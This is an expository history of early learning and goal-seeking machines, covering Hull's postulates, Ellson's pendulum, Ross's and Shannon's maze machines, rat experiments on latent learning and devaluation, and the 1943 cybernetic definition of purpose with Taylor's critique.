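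The first problem cycle starts with X at 100, Y at 70 and Z at 30. The pendulum swings to X, which is wrong, and X drops to 70. X and Y are now equal, the pendulum goes to X again, and X drops to 40. Y is then the strongest, so the pendulum tries Y, which also drops to 40. This tie goes to X too, which drops to 10. The pendulum then tries Y, which drops to 10. Z, still at 30, is now the strongest, and the pendulum succeeds on the sixth attempt.

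During the break that follows, X and Y recover some of what they lost, and the next cycle starts from 70, 50 and 40. The table compares Ellson's cycles with those Hull worked out in 1930 for a hypothetical organism.

| Cycle | Ellson's starting strengths (X, Y, Z) | Hull's starting strengths (X, Y, Z) | Order of responses in both | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 70, 30 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | X, X, Y, X, Y, Z | 6 |
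| 2 | 70, 50, 40 | 2.2, 1.5, 1.3 | X, Y, X, Z | 4 |
| 3 | 50, 40, 50 | 1.7, 1.2, 1.6 | X, Z | 2 |
| 4 | 40, 40, 60 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.9 | Z | 1 |

All of Ellson's figures fit a simple rule. A failure takes 30 units from a magnet, which regains 20 before the next cycle, so 10 are lost permanently. A success adds 10. In the first cycle X fails three times, so it falls from 100 to 10 and recovers to 70. At the start of the fourth cycle, Z leads by 20, and since only Z is still changing, its lead grows with every further success. Without the permanent loss, the pendulum would need many more cycles to stop making mistakes. Hull's figures follow a slightly different rule, because in his organism a failed response starts to recover while the animal is still trying the others. His X, for example, rises from 1.2 to 1.5 during the first attempt with Y.

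Cordeschi thinks this may be the first detailed match between intelligent performance in an organism and in an artificial model. The match is exact, even in the order of the mistakes, but the organism existed only in Hull's article, and Ellson had designed the machine to reproduce Hull's table. His success shows that a physical system can follow Hull's rules and that the rules produce learning, but it is not evidence that any rat follows them.

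The pendulum meets two of McDougall's marks that the electric dog missed. It changes its response when the old one fails, although nothing around it has changed, and it improves with practice. Hull described the same behaviour in his organism as "the persistence of effort at solution by means of varied response", and noted that people call such behaviour purposive to distinguish it from that of ordinary automatic machines. But Z is correct only because Ellson connected it to the part that adds strength. He could have made X correct by moving a few wires, and the pendulum would have been no better or worse off.

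Hull wrote in 1930 that an observer might call this kind of learning purposive, but that it is not the "type of purpose involving a plan". He thought engineers would need a radically new kind of automatic machine to produce that type, which he considered difficult but possible.

### The theory of 1937

In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Hull (1937) described what such a machine would have to do. He started from two opposed statements. The psychologist Albert Weiss had compared purposive behaviour to a raindrop travelling from leaf to brook to sea, and held that human behaviour involves the same physical factors in a more complicated form. The physicist Arthur Eddington had written that a world of ether and electrons might contain nonsense but not "damned nonsense", meaning that physics could not lead to a rational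 and morally responsible person. Hull objected that neither man had derived his position. He thought each should have stated his assumptions and deduced adaptive behaviour from them step by step, as in geometry, so that others could compare the results with observation.

His own attempt has six postulates. In plain terms they are:

1. A stimulus leaves a trace in the nervous system that fades gradually after the stimulus ends.
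2. If a trace and a reaction repeatedly occur together, while a drive such as hunger is active and close in time to reinforcement, the trace comes to evoke the reaction. The connection is weaker the further the pair is from the reinforcement.
3. A characteristic reaction to a characteristic stimulus marks each kind of reinforcement. Experiment has to determine which reaction it is.
4. A reaction that goes without reinforcement, or that something blocks, grows weaker, and much of the weakening spreads to other reactions.
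5. Gains and losses of strength both fade with time, but part of each is permanent.
6. Every reaction produces an internal stimulus, such as the feeling of a muscle contracting.

Hull derived thirteen theorems from these. Several concern trial and error, such as the prediction that an animal will repeat a mistake, then vary its response, and eventually settle on the correct one. The most important theorems for explaining purpose concern what he called the fractional anticipatory goal reaction. Gondra (2009) found from Hull's unpublished manuscripts that he arrived at this concept in 1930, when he was trying to explain how a goal seems to attract an animal. The idea that goals attract animals came from the Gestalt psychologists, who thought that associations between stimuli and responses could not account for the attraction.

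A hungry rat runs through a maze and eats at the end. It can chew only where there is food, but it can make a small part of the eating reaction, such as salivating, anywhere. Hunger is present when the rat eats, so by the second postulate hunger becomes able to evoke eating, including this small part. Hunger is also present at the start of the maze, so on later runs the rat begins to salivate there. By the sixth postulate, salivating produces an internal stimulus. This stimulus accompanies every turn the rat makes, and food follows, so it becomes connected to each of those turns and helps to evoke them, which helps bring the rat to the food and so to eating.

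Hull regarded this reaction as the physical basis of expectation and purpose. It removes the apparent paradox of a future goal causing present behaviour, because the cause is a present reaction produced by earlier meals. Hull could also use it to define mental terms by behaviour. An animal anticipates food if part of its eating reaction is active on the way to the food. It strives if, when frustrated, it shows varied sequences of action that this reaction directs to the same reinforcement, and that reinforcement is its goal.

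The theorem about striving assumes an animal that has learned two routes from the same starting point to the same food and prefers one of them. When an obstacle blocks the preferred route, the tendency to take it weakens, by the fourth postulate. Some of this weakening spreads to the tendency to take the other route, but that tendency remains strong enough for the animal to go that way. Since the anticipatory reaction accompanied both routes during learning, both count as directed to the food. The animal has therefore switched from one directed sequence to another with the same end, which meets the definition of striving. Hull added the corollary "Organisms will strive for goals."

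The proof partly supports the suspicion that Hull defined striving to suit this result. It assumes a second route to the food and enough strength to use it, and the change of route follows from the weakening of the first. The anticipatory reaction plays no part in that change and is brought in only afterwards, to make the behaviour count as directed. A pendulum with two strong magnets would switch from one to the other in the same way without anticipating anything. In Hull's terms, it would at most be seeking, which he defined as varied action under a common drive, with no anticipatory reaction required.

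The anticipatory reaction has a larger role in two other theorems, one about disappointment and one about transfer. The psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh had trained monkeys to expect one kind of food and secretly substituted another, which they would normally have eaten but now tended to refuse. Hull derived the refusal from an anticipatory reaction that prepares the animal for the first food and is frustrated by the second. In the transfer theorem, an animal that has learned two ways of getting food in one place, and has used only one of them in a new place, may turn to the other there without practice. Hull proposed that the new surroundings come to evoke the anticipatory reaction, which is already connected to both ways. He called this a low but genuine form of insight. Both theorems have consequences that can be observed, because an animal without the reaction should behave differently.

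The term "reinforcement" may also make the theory circular. Hull defined a reinforcing state of affairs as one that gives a stimulus the power to evoke a reaction. If that is the only way to identify one, then the statement that learning requires reinforcement is true by definition. Meehl (1950) quotes this objection to reinforcement theories and a partial answer, that food found to reinforce one response also reinforces other responses and works with other animals. Hull's third postulate offers a similar answer, because an experimenter who knows that eating marks reinforcement for a hungry animal can predict learning before it happens. Hull also admitted that theorists choose postulates to yield the results they want, and that this is circular until a theorem predicts something new. His own candidate, which no one had yet tested, was a theorem that if the correct response is weak and the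 wrong one fails often enough, the discouragement should spread and prevent the animal from ever trying the correct one.

### The experimental shortcut

Hull's postulates refer to stimuli and reactions, not electrons. He hoped that physicists would one day deduce the postulates from physics, but admitted that they were very far from doing so. In a footnote he suggested "a kind of experimental shortcut", which was to build a machine from inorganic materials that behaved exactly as the six postulates require. If his deductions were sound, the machine would also show all the behaviour described in the theorems, including striving. If it did so in practice, people could confidently say that physical means are enough to produce adaptive behaviour.

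This argument is better than Loeb's from the electric dog because it specifies in advance what the machine must be like inside and what it must then do. Hull also held that two similar processes are essentially the same if both follow from the same postulates by the same reasoning, and that otherwise the resemblance may be superficial. By that standard, the heated-tube circuit did not show redintegration, even though its lamp lit at the right times.

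The existing machines met only some of the postulates. The heated tubes had a fading trace and a learned connection, the storage cells added extinction, and Ellson's magnets added losses that were partly permanent. Under Hull's fourth postulate, published two years after Ellson's work, the failure of one response weakens the others too. But in Ellson's first cycle, Y stays at 70 while X falls from 100 to 40, so his pendulum could never give up in the way Hull's theorem describes. It also had nothing like an anticipatory goal reaction, which any machine would need in order to strive in Hull's sense, and which Krueger and Hull had listed as an unsolved problem in 1931.

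Hull never built the machine his footnote describes. In 1930 he wrote in his notebooks that years of thought on the subject would keep him "well ahead of the pack", but by the middle of the decade he had given up his plans to build machines, and the published notebooks do not explain why. Cordeschi judges that the programme never got beyond simple models of conditioning. Ellson's pendulum did achieve the simplest trial and error, but the shortcut was still only a proposal. Thomas Ross, an electrical engineer who shared Hull's aims, had more success with a machine that ran a maze.

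Hull held that consciousness exists but explains nothing in his system. He left it out of his postulates because he had found no theorem that it would help to derive, and he thought it "appears to be itself a problem needing solution". He invited anyone who disagreed to produce a set of postulates about consciousness and deduce behaviour from them. He suspected that the insistence on consciousness came from medieval theology, which required an immortal part of the person that was responsible for the person's conduct and could be rewarded or punished after death.

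The invitation was fair to people who claimed that consciousness explains behaviour. But Hull had replaced awareness of food with a reaction such as salivation, which an animal might well make without being aware of anything. McDougall counted awareness of the goal as part of purpose, so he could have accepted every theorem and still denied that the animal it described had a purpose.

### Craik's use of Hull's idea

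In 1930 Hull argued that when events follow one another in a regular order, an animal that responds to each of them acquires "a kind of replica" of that part of the world, an idea that outlasted his circuits. Each response produces an internal stimulus, which becomes connected to the next response. Eventually the first event alone can set off the whole chain, and the animal can make the last response before the last event arrives. If the last event is a blow, the animal has already moved away. Hull thought a machine with such replicas could reach a degree of freedom and spontaneity that designers of ordinary machines would find inconceivable.

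Kenneth Craik, the British psychologist who accused McDougall of thinking only of rigid machines, took this up in the early 1940s. He wanted to follow Hull's approach "even more unswervingly" than Hull had, although he thought some of its applications trivial. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he treated the nervous system as a calculating machine that can model external events and so anticipate them. He used "model" to mean a physical system whose parts are related in the same way as those of the process it imitates, even if it looks nothing like that process. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, which converts the causes of the tides into gear positions, lets the gears turn, and converts the result back into the height of the water.

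The two ideas are close, but the tide predictor's gears can give the height of a tide that has never occurred, whereas Hull's replica, a chain of learned responses, only repeats a sequence that the animal has already been through. Craik could also draw on feedback, which none of Hull's machines used.

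## The maze machines of Ross and Shannon

Hull's circuits and Ellson's pendulum each learned a single response, but a maze requires a series of responses in the right order. In 1935 a machine in Seattle learned a series of twelve. Thomas Ross did most of the work on it as a student at the University of Washington, and the psychologist Stevenson Smith presented it to the public. Time reported that Smith and a helper had spent five years on it. Ross had already built an arm that could point out the way through a maze, according to *a cybernetic zoo*, a web page about early artificial animals.

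Newspapers called the new machine a mechanical rat. The press reports in *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze* describe a three-wheeled car about a foot long, with a small electric motor, that ran through a forty-foot maze of wooden tracks. The track had twelve Y-shaped forks. One branch of each fork led to the next and the other to a dead end.

The car tends to bear right, so at the first fork it takes the right-hand branch. If that branch is a dead end, the car hits a bumper, backs out past the fork and turns left when it goes forward again. At the start of each new section, two metal feelers brush against blocks beside the track. The memory is a disk with twelve tabs, one for each fork. Each tab can be set to make the car turn right or left, and hitting a dead end switches the tab for that fork from right to left. The disk makes one full turn during a run, so on the second run each tab comes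 round at its own fork and the car reaches the end without a mistake.

Cordeschi describes the dead end as on the right at every fork. The disk would then not need twelve tabs, because a single switch from "always right" to "always left" would solve the maze. Ross himself says only that the right-hand passage may be blocked, and the disk makes sense if the dead ends can be on either side. Twelve forks with two possibilities each give 2¹², or 4,096, different mazes, and the disk can store the solution to any one of them.

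The disk counts forks but cannot recognise them. If someone put the trained car at the sixth fork with the disk in its starting position, the car would make the turn that was correct for the first fork. Moving a wall would probably also make the car fail. If a tab were set to left and someone blocked the left branch, the car would hit the wall, but the tab would not change because a collision can only set it to left. According to Time's report, the car starts out set to turn right at every fork, so a person probably had to reset it for a new maze.

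### What Ross thought a working machine proves

Ross was answering people who said that a machine could never behave intelligently. In 1938, in passages that Cordeschi quotes, he argued that one way to be fairly sure of understanding a mechanism is to build it. To find a sufficient condition for learning, one should therefore try to build a machine that learns. If it works, it proves that "a machine is capable of that kind of performance", but not that only this kind of machine could do it, because engineers know that very different mechanisms often produce the same result. Ross also said that "nothing could be further from the truth" than some people's assumption that the builder of a learning machine must think it works physically as an animal does.

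This claim is more careful than Loeb's treatment of the electric dog as evidence about moths, but it leaves open what the mechanism is sufficient for. Smith boasted to reporters that no living organism could be relied on to make no mistakes after one practice run, and critics could use the same fact against the machine. Rats learn a maze gradually and go on making occasional errors. The disk is sufficient for a perfect second run, but psychologists were not trying to explain perfect second runs. In 1935 Ross had set a stricter standard for the synthetic method: comparing the machines' behaviour with that of intelligent creatures. By that standard the disk is a poor theory of the rat, and Ellson's pendulum is a better one because it dropped its errors over several cycles.

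Cordeschi mentions that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky later answered such complaints by saying that critics of machine intelligence keep redefining intelligence to exclude whatever a machine has just done. The reply works against anyone who had said that no machine could change its behaviour through memory, since Ross's car did so. A person who then asks for gradual learning is asking for something else. But a new demand isn't always an evasion. Psychologists had reasons unrelated to machines for thinking that a rat in a maze does more than store a list of turns. Their most famous experiment came out in 1930, five years before the car ran.

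### Shannon's mouse

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built two maze machines at Bell Telephone Laboratories around 1950. Sugimoto (2010), in *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, reconstructs both from Shannon's papers. In the first, motors moved a metal finger through a five-by-five maze, and an operator could put walls between any two squares. About 75 relays controlled it. The second and better-known machine kept the main circuits but hid the moving part under the floor, from where an electromagnet pulled a wooden mouse containing a magnet. The mouse's copper whiskers closed a circuit when they touched a wall. This version had about 110 relays, according to Shannon's *Computers and Automata* (1953).

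Two relays belong to each square. Together they can be in four states, which stand for north, south, east and west, and they store the direction in which the mouse last left that square. The machine uses this memory in two ways:

- In search, the mouse does not begin with the stored direction. It begins with the next one anticlockwise and keeps turning anticlockwise until it finds an opening. It skips the side it came in by unless every other way is blocked.
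- In recall, which begins once the mouse has reached the goal, it leaves each square in the stored direction.

Shannon added the skip during development. Before that, the machine often went back the way it had come and took about three times as long to solve a maze.

A six-square maze shows how this works. Squares 1, 2 and 3 run along the top row, with 4, 5 and 6 below them, and north is at the top. Walls surround the maze, and the only inner wall is between 5 and 6. The mouse starts in square 1, the goal is in square 3, and every memory happens to be set to north.

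| Move | Square | Stored direction | What the mouse does | New stored direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | North | Hits west wall, goes south to 4 | South |
| 2 | 4 | North | Hits west and south walls, goes east to 5 | East |
| 3 | 5 | North | Skips west, hits south and east walls, goes north to 2 | North |
| 4 | 2 | North | Goes west to 1 | West |
| 5 | 1 | South | Skips east, hits north and west walls, goes south to 4 | South |
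| 6 | 4 | East | Skips north, hits west and south walls, goes east to 5 | East |
| 7 | 5 | North | Skips west, hits south and east walls, goes north to 2 | North |
| 8 | 2 | West | Skips south, goes east to 3, the goal | East |

The mouse makes a full circle before it finds the goal. On its second visit to square 2 it doesn't repeat its mistake, because the memory there now holds west and the search starts from the next direction. In recall, the stored directions take it from 1 through 4, 5 and 2 to the goal in four moves, without touching a wall.

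Those directions cannot send the mouse in a circle as long as the walls don't move. Each one leads either to the goal or to a square that the mouse left for the last time later in the search, so following them always ends at the goal. They don't always give the shortest route, though Sugimoto describes them that way. The mouse could have gone from 1 through 2 to 3 in two moves. The stored route is certain to be the shortest only in a maze that has a single route between any two squares.

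If someone changes a solved maze, the mouse follows the old route until it hits a wall, then tries other directions and revises its memory. But it can get stuck in a loop. Suppose the inner wall moves from between squares 5 and 6 to between 2 and 3, so that the way to the goal now runs through 6. Starting from 1, the mouse follows its stored route through 4 and 5 to 2, where it tries to go east and hits the new wall. It turns anticlockwise, hits the north wall and goes west to 1, then keeps circling through the same four squares. It never tries the new opening from 5 to 6 because the stored direction at 5 is north and nothing blocks that way.

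Shannon dealt with this by adding a counter, which he called the discouragement circuit. A five-by-five maze has 25 squares, so a good route takes at most 24 moves. If the mouse has not reached the goal by then, the counter switches the machine back to search. In the example, the mouse would then try east before north at square 5 and reach the goal through 6.

In the full maze, the finger machine usually needed 100 to 200 moves to find the goal, and never more than 1,000. Repeating a path it had already learned took 12 to 15 seconds. Hendrik Bode, who headed mathematics at Bell Labs, observed in 1951 that a few rules for leaving a square completely determine what the machine does.

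### Whether storing a route is learning

Shannon offered a rough definition of learning that does not mention minds. It requires a class of environments and a measure of success that can be applied over periods much shorter than the machine's life. If the machine's success tends to improve with time across that class, the machine is learning to adapt to those environments, relative to that measure. The wider and more complex the class, the more significant the learning.

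Both maze machines learn by this definition if success means reaching the end with few wrong turns. A clockwork car with the right turns cut into a cam would not, because its first run would be as good as its last. The definition also explains why the learning of Shannon's mouse is more impressive than that of Ross's car, since the mouse can adapt to many more mazes. The car can adapt to 4,096. The mouse's five-by-five grid has 40 places for an inner wall, which allow about a trillion patterns, although in many of them the mouse could not reach the goal. The mouse can also start from any square it has visited, add unexplored squares to what it has stored, and replace a solution that no longer works.

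The tabs and relays store the results of the machine's own attempts, and the stored results remove errors from later attempts, which is adaptation in the ordinary sense. Someone may object that the machines only make a recording, as a gramophone does, but a gramophone's records do not make it better at anything. The machines' adaptation is narrow, since nothing the mouse learns in one maze helps it in the next, whereas an animal may get better at mazes in general.

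A harder question is whether the machine runs in order to reach the goal or only repeats stored turns that end there. Psychologists were asking the same question about rats.

### Rats that learned without a reward

In the theories of Thorndike and Hull, rewards connect stimuli to responses, so a trained rat makes each turn in a maze because the stimuli at that point evoke it. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought this described rats' behaviour poorly. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that he caricatured the theory as one in which an animal responds more and more "helplessly" to stimuli that call out its walkings and turnings, and that the theory's supporters liked to compare the nervous system to a telephone switchboard. Ross's car fits the caricature very well, because one tab after another triggers a turn.

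Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known evidence against the theory in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped units once a day and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. The first group found food at the end every day, and the second never did. The third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it every day from the eleventh.

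The first group steadily made fewer errors, while the other two improved only somewhat. The third group's errors fell sharply as soon as food appeared, and it soon did slightly better than the group that had always had food. If food built up the correct turns, the third group should have needed many rewarded runs to catch up. Ormrod (2008) concludes that the rats in the third group had learned as much as those in the first, and that the result casts doubt on the law of effect. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats' behaviour did not show what they had learned until they had a use for it.

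Defenders of the law can point to the modest improvement of the unrewarded rats and argue that leaving the maze may have been a small reward. A follower of Hull could add that the food quickly produced an anticipatory goal reaction, which then brought out turns that the rats had already half learned. He would keep the connections between stimulus and response, but he would concede Tolman's main point that what an animal has learned is separate from what it does, and that a reward can change its behaviour without having produced the learning.

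Tolman later wrote that rats acquire a "cognitive map" of the maze, and many psychologists have taken him to mean an inner representation. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that they are reading later psychology into his text. *Ambivalent Tolman* makes a similar point about the words "purpose" and "expectation" in his early work, though it grants that his ambiguous prose invites such readings. The experiment does not depend on which interpretation is correct.

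### A reward the animal no longer wants

Latent learning shows that rats can store a route without a reward, but not that a rat running to food is running because of the food. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a more direct test, now known as outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. Then, with no lever present, they made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for and others after eating the free ones, so each rat came to avoid one kind. Finally they brought back the lever but supplied no pellets.

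The rats that had learned to dislike the lever's pellets pressed it less than the others did. The final stage had to be run without pellets. If pressing had still produced them, the rats could have discovered that the lever now led to something nasty, and the law of effect would explain why they stopped. Without pellets, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. A general drop in activity after illness can't explain the difference, because the second group had also been ill and kept pressing.

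Adams soon found a limit to this result. Rats that had pressed the lever many more times in training kept pressing it after he had made the pellets unappealing to them. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed early in training and habitual later, and an observer who only watched the rats press would see no difference.

### Deutsch's machine and the short cut

By 1954 J. A. Deutsch, a psychologist in his twenties at Oxford, had built a maze machine on a different principle. It consisted of a trolley with a headlamp, photoelectric cells at important points in the maze, 23 relays and six uniselectors, which are rotary switches from telephone exchanges. The web page *1954 – Maze-Solving Machine* draws on the science writer Martin Gardner, who wrote in 1961 that the machine could transfer its training to a maze whose paths had different lengths and shapes but were connected in the same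 way. It would also use a short cut added to the maze.

Deutsch's theory of animal learning suggests how a machine could do this. In this theory, an animal learns the order of the landmarks on the way to a goal. When it wants the goal, it heads for the latest landmark in that order that it can detect. If a new opening brings a later landmark within reach, the animal takes the opening at once, without having tried it or worked out that the route is shorter. Deutsch called his machine one "with insight", and it does find a route that it has never practised, but only if the short cut exposes it to a landmark it already knows.

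### How the machines would do on these tests

None of the three builders repeated the rat experiments on a machine, but the designs allow a fair guess at the results. For Deutsch's machine, this guess assumes that the machine followed his theory.

| Test | Ross's car | Shannon's mouse | Deutsch's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order of turns, different distances | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Untried short cut | Fail | Fail | Pass |
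| Latent learning | Fail | Partial pass | Pass |
| Outcome devaluation | Fail | Fail | Pass only with two or more goals |

Ross's car does surprisingly well on the first test because it counts forks, so stretching the track between them makes no difference. The mouse stores its directions square by square, so a longer corridor puts it in squares where its stored directions are wrong. Both machines fail on short cuts. If a short cut bypassed some of the forks, the car's disk would no longer match the track. The mouse detects walls only by hitting them, so it would go straight past a new gap, as it did at square 5.

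The car needs no reward to learn, since the bumps alone set its tabs. That isn't enough for latent learning, because the car always uses what it has stored and would run perfectly the second time with nothing at the end of the track. Tolman's unrewarded rats, by contrast, kept entering blind alleys that they could have avoided. The mouse can store directions before it uses them. As it wanders through a maze with no goal, its stored directions always lead from every square it has visited to the square it is in now. If someone puts a goal in the next square it enters, it can immediately run there from any of those squares, although the goal has added nothing to its memory and has only switched it from search to recall. But if the goal appears in a square that the mouse passed through earlier, the stored directions don't lead there and the mouse has to search again, whereas a rat with a real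 map of the maze would not.

The devaluation test would require someone to make the goal bad for the mouse, perhaps by carrying it there and switching on a circuit that stands for illness. Back at the start, the mouse would run to the goal as quickly as ever, because its relays store only directions, not what lies at the end of them. Adding a relay that stopped the motor whenever the goal had gone bad would not be enough to pass, because the mouse would then go nowhere, like a rat too ill to move. The test requires the animal to give up one reward while still working for another. The mouse would need a second goal with its own set of directions, which at two relays a square means another fifty relays, and a switch for each goal to show whether it was still worth reaching. Such a machine could stop running to one goal and keep running to the other, whereas Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing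 for pellets they no longer wanted.

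## The target-seeking torpedo and the 1943 definition of purpose

Unlike Shannon's mouse, which returned to its goal by a route stored in its relays, a homing torpedo steers by the noise its target is making. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used a target-seeking torpedo to argue that some machines are purposeful in their own right. They identified teleological behaviour, meaning behaviour that aims at an end, with behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

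During the war, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it, as Pickering describes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, scholars widely regard the 1943 article as the founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener and his colleagues considered calling themselves the Teleological Society.

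### How the torpedo corrects its course

Rosenblueth and colleagues did not explain how their torpedo finds its target, but the acoustic torpedoes that navies brought into service later in 1943 show one way to do it. Such a torpedo carries hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on both sides. Its body partly shields the hydrophone on the far side from the noise of the ship's propellers, so the nearer one gives the stronger signal. A circuit compares the signals and turns the rudder towards the stronger one, in the same way that the electric dog steers by light. As the torpedo swings round, the signals become more equal and the rudder straightens. If the ship changes course, the signals become unequal again and the torpedo turns to follow.

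Feedback can also make a machine miss, especially if the correction comes late. Suppose the torpedo has been pointing 10 degrees to one side of the ship, and it now starts to turn each second by 1.2 times the error. If each turn depends on the present error, the torpedo overshoots by 2 degrees, comes back to within 0.4 degrees and soon settles. If each turn depends on the error one second earlier, the first turn still takes it 2 degrees past the ship, but the next is based on the old error of 10 degrees, so the torpedo swings another 12 degrees the wrong way. The swings then grow, with peaks of about 14, 19 and 26 degrees on alternate sides. The feedback has become positive, because each correction arrives after the error has changed sides.

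The three men saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. These patients look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The three suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. *Purpose, feedback and homeostasis* examines a controversy among psychologists in the 1950s over whether negative feedback explained purposive behaviour or only gave older notions a new name. The cerebellar patients are good evidence that it did more than rename them, because calling a movement "purposive" would not lead anyone to expect the hand to swing more widely as it nears its target.

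### The classification of behaviour

The 1943 article classifies behaviour by four yes-or-no questions, each of which applies only if the answer to the previous one is yes. For the torpedo, the first three answers are yes, and the fourth depends on its design.

| Question | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | A torpedo under power | A thrown stone |
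| Can one interpret what it does as directed to a goal? | A torpedo hunting a ship | A clock |
| Do signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is going on? | A torpedo hunting a ship | A snake striking at a frog |
| Does it head for where the goal is going to be? | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

"Behaviour" here means any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. The method is to study how a thing's effects on its surroundings depend on what happens to it, without considering its internal structure. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could therefore classify animals and machines in one scheme while admitting that the two differ greatly inside.

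Active and passive behaviour differ in where the energy for the response comes from. An active object may store energy from elsewhere, as a battery does, but the event it responds to does not directly power the response. For example, a ship's noise does not supply the energy that moves the torpedo's rudder. A soaring bird counts as passive because it uses energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as aimed at a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that this was vague, but defended it by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to his mouth, not which muscles to contract. They also rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette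 wheel is designed to produce random results, and a clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any final condition. A gun may serve someone's purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a target is not part of how it works. By contrast, they called machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

A cat that runs to where a mouse will be is making a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting an arrow at one requires a still higher order. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction their nervous systems can manage.

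The category of purposeful behaviour without feedback is problematic. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement by sight, but it sees the frog first, so a signal from the goal starts the strike. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also gives the example of a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object, although the machine does not respond to light. This machine receives no signal from the goal, so it is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun, which the paper gives as an example of a machine without a purpose of its own.

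Their scheme also leaves out learning. When Shannon's mouse runs a maze from memory, it follows stored directions and receives no signal from the goal until it arrives. It therefore falls into the class without feedback, with the snake and below the electric dog. The scheme is useful for describing how an object steers, but it does not measure how well the object adapts.

### Purpose without backward causation

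People had rejected teleology chiefly because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. If the torpedo turns left in order to hit the ship, a collision that has not happened yet appears to be causing the turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoided this problem by defining teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the current error. The rudder turns because the left hydrophone is giving the stronger signal, whether or not the torpedo goes on to hit the ship.

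On this definition a system can be both teleological and deterministic, so the opposite of teleology is behaviour without feedback. Six years earlier, Hull had similarly explained goal-seeking without a future cause, using his anticipatory goal reaction, which is also a present event. But Hull's rat must already have eaten at the end of the maze, whereas a torpedo can pursue a ship without any earlier experience.

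### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected that the definition covered far too much. His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) appeared in the same journal as the definition. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever something near it moves. The definition of purpose depends on "correlation", a word the 1943 paper used only once and did not explain. Taylor observed that the hands of a clock are correlated with each other in the ordinary sense. A stone that rolls downhill until it hits a tree also ends up in a definite position relative to another object.

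Negative feedback looked more precise. Taylor described it as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object and opposing what it is doing. In one of his examples, a gust of wind pushes a pendulum aside, and the pendulum swings back to its lowest point in smaller and smaller arcs. The further it moves from that point, the harder gravity pulls it back, so it seems to have feedback too. Wiener and his colleagues could have answered that a pendulum is passive, because the gust supplies the energy for its return. But they had also allowed an active object to store energy it has only just received, and a raised pendulum arguably does that.

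Taylor's other main complaint was about the observer. The 1943 definition speaks of behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without quietly bringing in human purposes. For example, a successful torpedo reaches the ship, makes a loud noise and destroys itself. People call only the first of these its goal, presumably because they know why navies buy torpedoes.

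Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their article. In response to the charge that their definition was too broad, they accepted that a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel were purposeful, and treated purposefulness as a matter of degree. This is consistent, but it concedes much of Taylor's point, since the original definition was meant to distinguish torpedoes from machines such as clocks.

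An observer can find out what goal a machine pursues by changing the conditions and watching what it does. The goal cannot simply be whatever the designer had in mind, because a weapon could turn out to pursue people its designer never meant it to kill. During the war, ships towed noise-makers, and acoustic torpedoes went for the noise-makers. This shows that the torpedo pursues a source of noise rather than a ship as such, whatever the navy wanted. The same experiment can correct an observer who attributed the wrong purpose to a machine, but it does not settle whether "purpose" is the right word for the tendency it reveals.

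The reply also gives the example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car following a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering instead of a human driver. It may make very little difference for predicting the car's path, but it does matter for other predictions, such as whether the car will stop if the man turns out to be the driver's brother.

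Taylor answered at once. He admitted that he should have said what he meant by purpose, and proposed that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for something together with a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He took this definition from the philosopher C. J. Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926). He also noted that Ralph Barton Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) had discussed a thesis nearly identical to that of Taylor's opponents, with thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. Perry's own provisional definition was closer to Taylor's. It held that an action is purposeful when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation.

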